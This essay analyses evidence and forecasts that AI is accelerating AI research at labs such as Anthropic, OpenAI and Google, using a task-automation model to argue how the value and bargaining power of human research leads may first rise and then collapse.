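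Google, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe different models, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon in between. If they describe the same models, the October report deserves more weight, because it relied on measurements and Kavukcuoglu had new models to promote.

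Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if Anthropic's overall pace really has doubled, its researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Better algorithms are only one source of better models, so doubling the pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra tentatively estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

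Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to support Cotra, but self-reports are unreliable. METR (2026) warned that people in an earlier study had overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is also far below Cotra's ten, partly because Kwa counted only the gain from coding, and only up to the spring. The rest of the difference depends largely on whether the pace has doubled. If it has risen by only a tenth, Cotra's reasoning would give a much smaller gain.

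Anthropic expects AI to do much more of this work. Cotra quotes the company's statement in its S-1, the share prospectus, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets that threshold if it progresses twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks it already has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. A prospectus has to attract investors as well as warn them, so Anthropic's statements in it aren't neutral forecasts. But if the plan succeeds fully, Anthropic will no longer depend on research leads.

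### Why automation can raise researchers' value and then destroy it

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Let $\alpha$ be the share that AI can do, $L$ the amount of human labour and $X$ the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of researchers it could replace on those tasks. Research output is then

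$$R = \left[\alpha \left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from models of the wider economy. At that value the tasks are complements, so a lab can't make up for badly chosen experiments by writing more code.

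Differentiating the formula gives the value of a little more human labour:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial L} = \left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{R}{L}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

Automation raises $R/L$ by giving each person more AI labour to work with, but it also lowers $1-\alpha$, the share of tasks that need a person. At first the gain from more AI labour outweighs the loss of tasks, but later the loss is larger.

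Suppose a lab has ten times as much AI labour as human labour. In the table, research output and the value of one more researcher both equal 1 before any automation.

| Tasks only people can do | Research output | Value of another researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 35% | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 9% or less | 11.0 | 1.0 |

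An additional researcher adds the most value when about a third of the tasks still require people. Once that share falls to 9 percent, these tasks no longer occupy all the lab's researchers, so some go back to work that AI can also do. The formula above then stops applying, and output is $L + X$.

The researcher's bargaining position is far worse at the end than at the start, even though a final value of 1.0 looks like a return to normal. At first, the lab could not buy a substitute for a researcher at any price, but by the end it can buy compute that does the same work. If the compute for a year of a researcher's work costs $20,000, the lab has little reason to pay a person more than that. Tadepalli's model doesn't cover full automation because it always keeps some tasks that only humans can do, but the same reasoning would apply to everyone once the last of those tasks was automated.

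More AI labour makes the boom larger and the fall steeper. If the lab had a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, the value of another researcher would peak at about 25, when people were needed for about 13 percent of tasks. It would fall back to 1 when they were needed for 1 percent.

Tadepalli's other estimates give a rough idea of how long the fall might take. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. At that rate, the fall from the peak would take about six months in the table's case and a year with a hundred times as much AI labour. At the slowest rate in Tadepalli's range, those times would be 16 months and more than two and a half years. These estimates assume that the amount of AI labour stays fixed.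 If it grew, the fall would end later.

They also assume that AI can do any task short enough for it. A lead may need only ten minutes to decide whether to stop a training run, yet AI may remain bad at such decisions long after it can write software that would take a person a month to write. If so, the last few tasks could take far longer to automate than the trend implies.

The model also assumes that every researcher can move to whatever work is left, and this simplification matters even more for research leads. Somebody who has spent years writing data software may be no good at choosing experiments. If only leads can do the remaining tasks, their value will rise by more than the table shows, while other researchers will lose their value as soon as AI takes over coding.

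### More valuable than ever, or nearly replaceable

The case that leads are scarcer than ever is that AI has taken over work thousands of people could already do, such as writing code and running well-defined experiments. People are still needed to choose the methods for a large run, which far fewer can do. Each lead's decisions also direct more work than before, so a bad decision or a vacancy wastes more of it. Cunningham and colleagues list "lack of taste" among the reasons a shortage of human labour could still hold research back.

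They also estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That gain would have to be at least 15 percent per point for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. The gain has been rising, but on this estimate labs still need to add people or compute.

Replacing beginners with AI could make the shortage worse. The Information reported that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be in short supply. If fewer people get internships in 2026, labs will have fewer candidates for lead roles in 2029, which will be a problem if AI still can't do that job.

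The opposing case is that replacing a lead can't take longer than the wait for AI that can do the same job. If training a lead takes three years but AI will be good enough in 18 months, the replacement time is 18 months, and it gets shorter every month. When a lead threatens to leave, an employer that would once have paid almost anything to keep them might then delay a project instead.

Several forecasts put that date close. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios'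 *Behind the Curtain* (2026) in May that the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was more than 60 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

These four forecasts are not fully independent evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of the speed-up at one lab, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data, and OpenAI and Clark were describing what their companies are trying to build. Anthropic also admits that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one may not come from more compute and data, although it thinks a stall is unlikely.

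Axios reported that some researchers already expect their skills to stop earning a premium. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that engineers with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their good fortune changed. Lilian Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI, so some of the people with the most to lose from the end of this premium are helping to bring it about. Researchers who own shares in a lab are partly protected, since the shares may rise if automating research works.

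Leads who believe their bargaining power won't last have a reason to use it soon. Employers who share that belief should resist long contracts, but may pay even more for the next 12 months if being first to automate research is worth enough to them.

For a training run that starts now, the evidence suggests that research talent is still scarce. METR found that AI was assisting researchers at Anthropic but not yet doing the most important work alone, and Google's engineers were still involved in most code changes. The argument that AI can replace researchers relies mostly on forecasts, and it matters more for a five-year pay package than for a resignation next week.

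| What to watch | If leads are becoming scarcer | If AI is replacing leads |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring | Falls for routine work, while labs still train a few likely leads | Falls, and labs stop training leads too |
| Pay by role | The gap between leads and other researchers widens | The gap narrows, and labs offer leads shorter deals |
| Output per researcher | Rises much more under experienced leads | Rises about equally whoever is in charge |
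| Human intervention | Falls for coding but not for choosing and judging | Falls for choosing and judging as well |
| A lead's departure | Slows the lab more than it used to | Hardly slows the lab |

Junior hiring is the easiest sign to observe but the least useful on its own, because it would fall in both cases. The more important sign is whether labs also stop preparing people to become leads. Junior pay hasn't neatly fit either case so far, since doctoral interns in China earn far more than they did two years ago.

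If labs published pay by role, it would be more informative than a company-wide average, which could rise simply because a lab had stopped hiring lower-paid staff.

The best test would compare output per researcher across teams with the same AI tools and research compute, some under experienced leads and some under capable newcomers. The lab would need to measure output by counting improvements that survived in a large training run, rather than lines of code, because newcomers with good agents can produce as many lines as anyone. If the newcomers' teams began to match the experienced leads' teams, experience would no longer be scarce in the way that matters to an employer, even if the number of experienced people hadn't changed.
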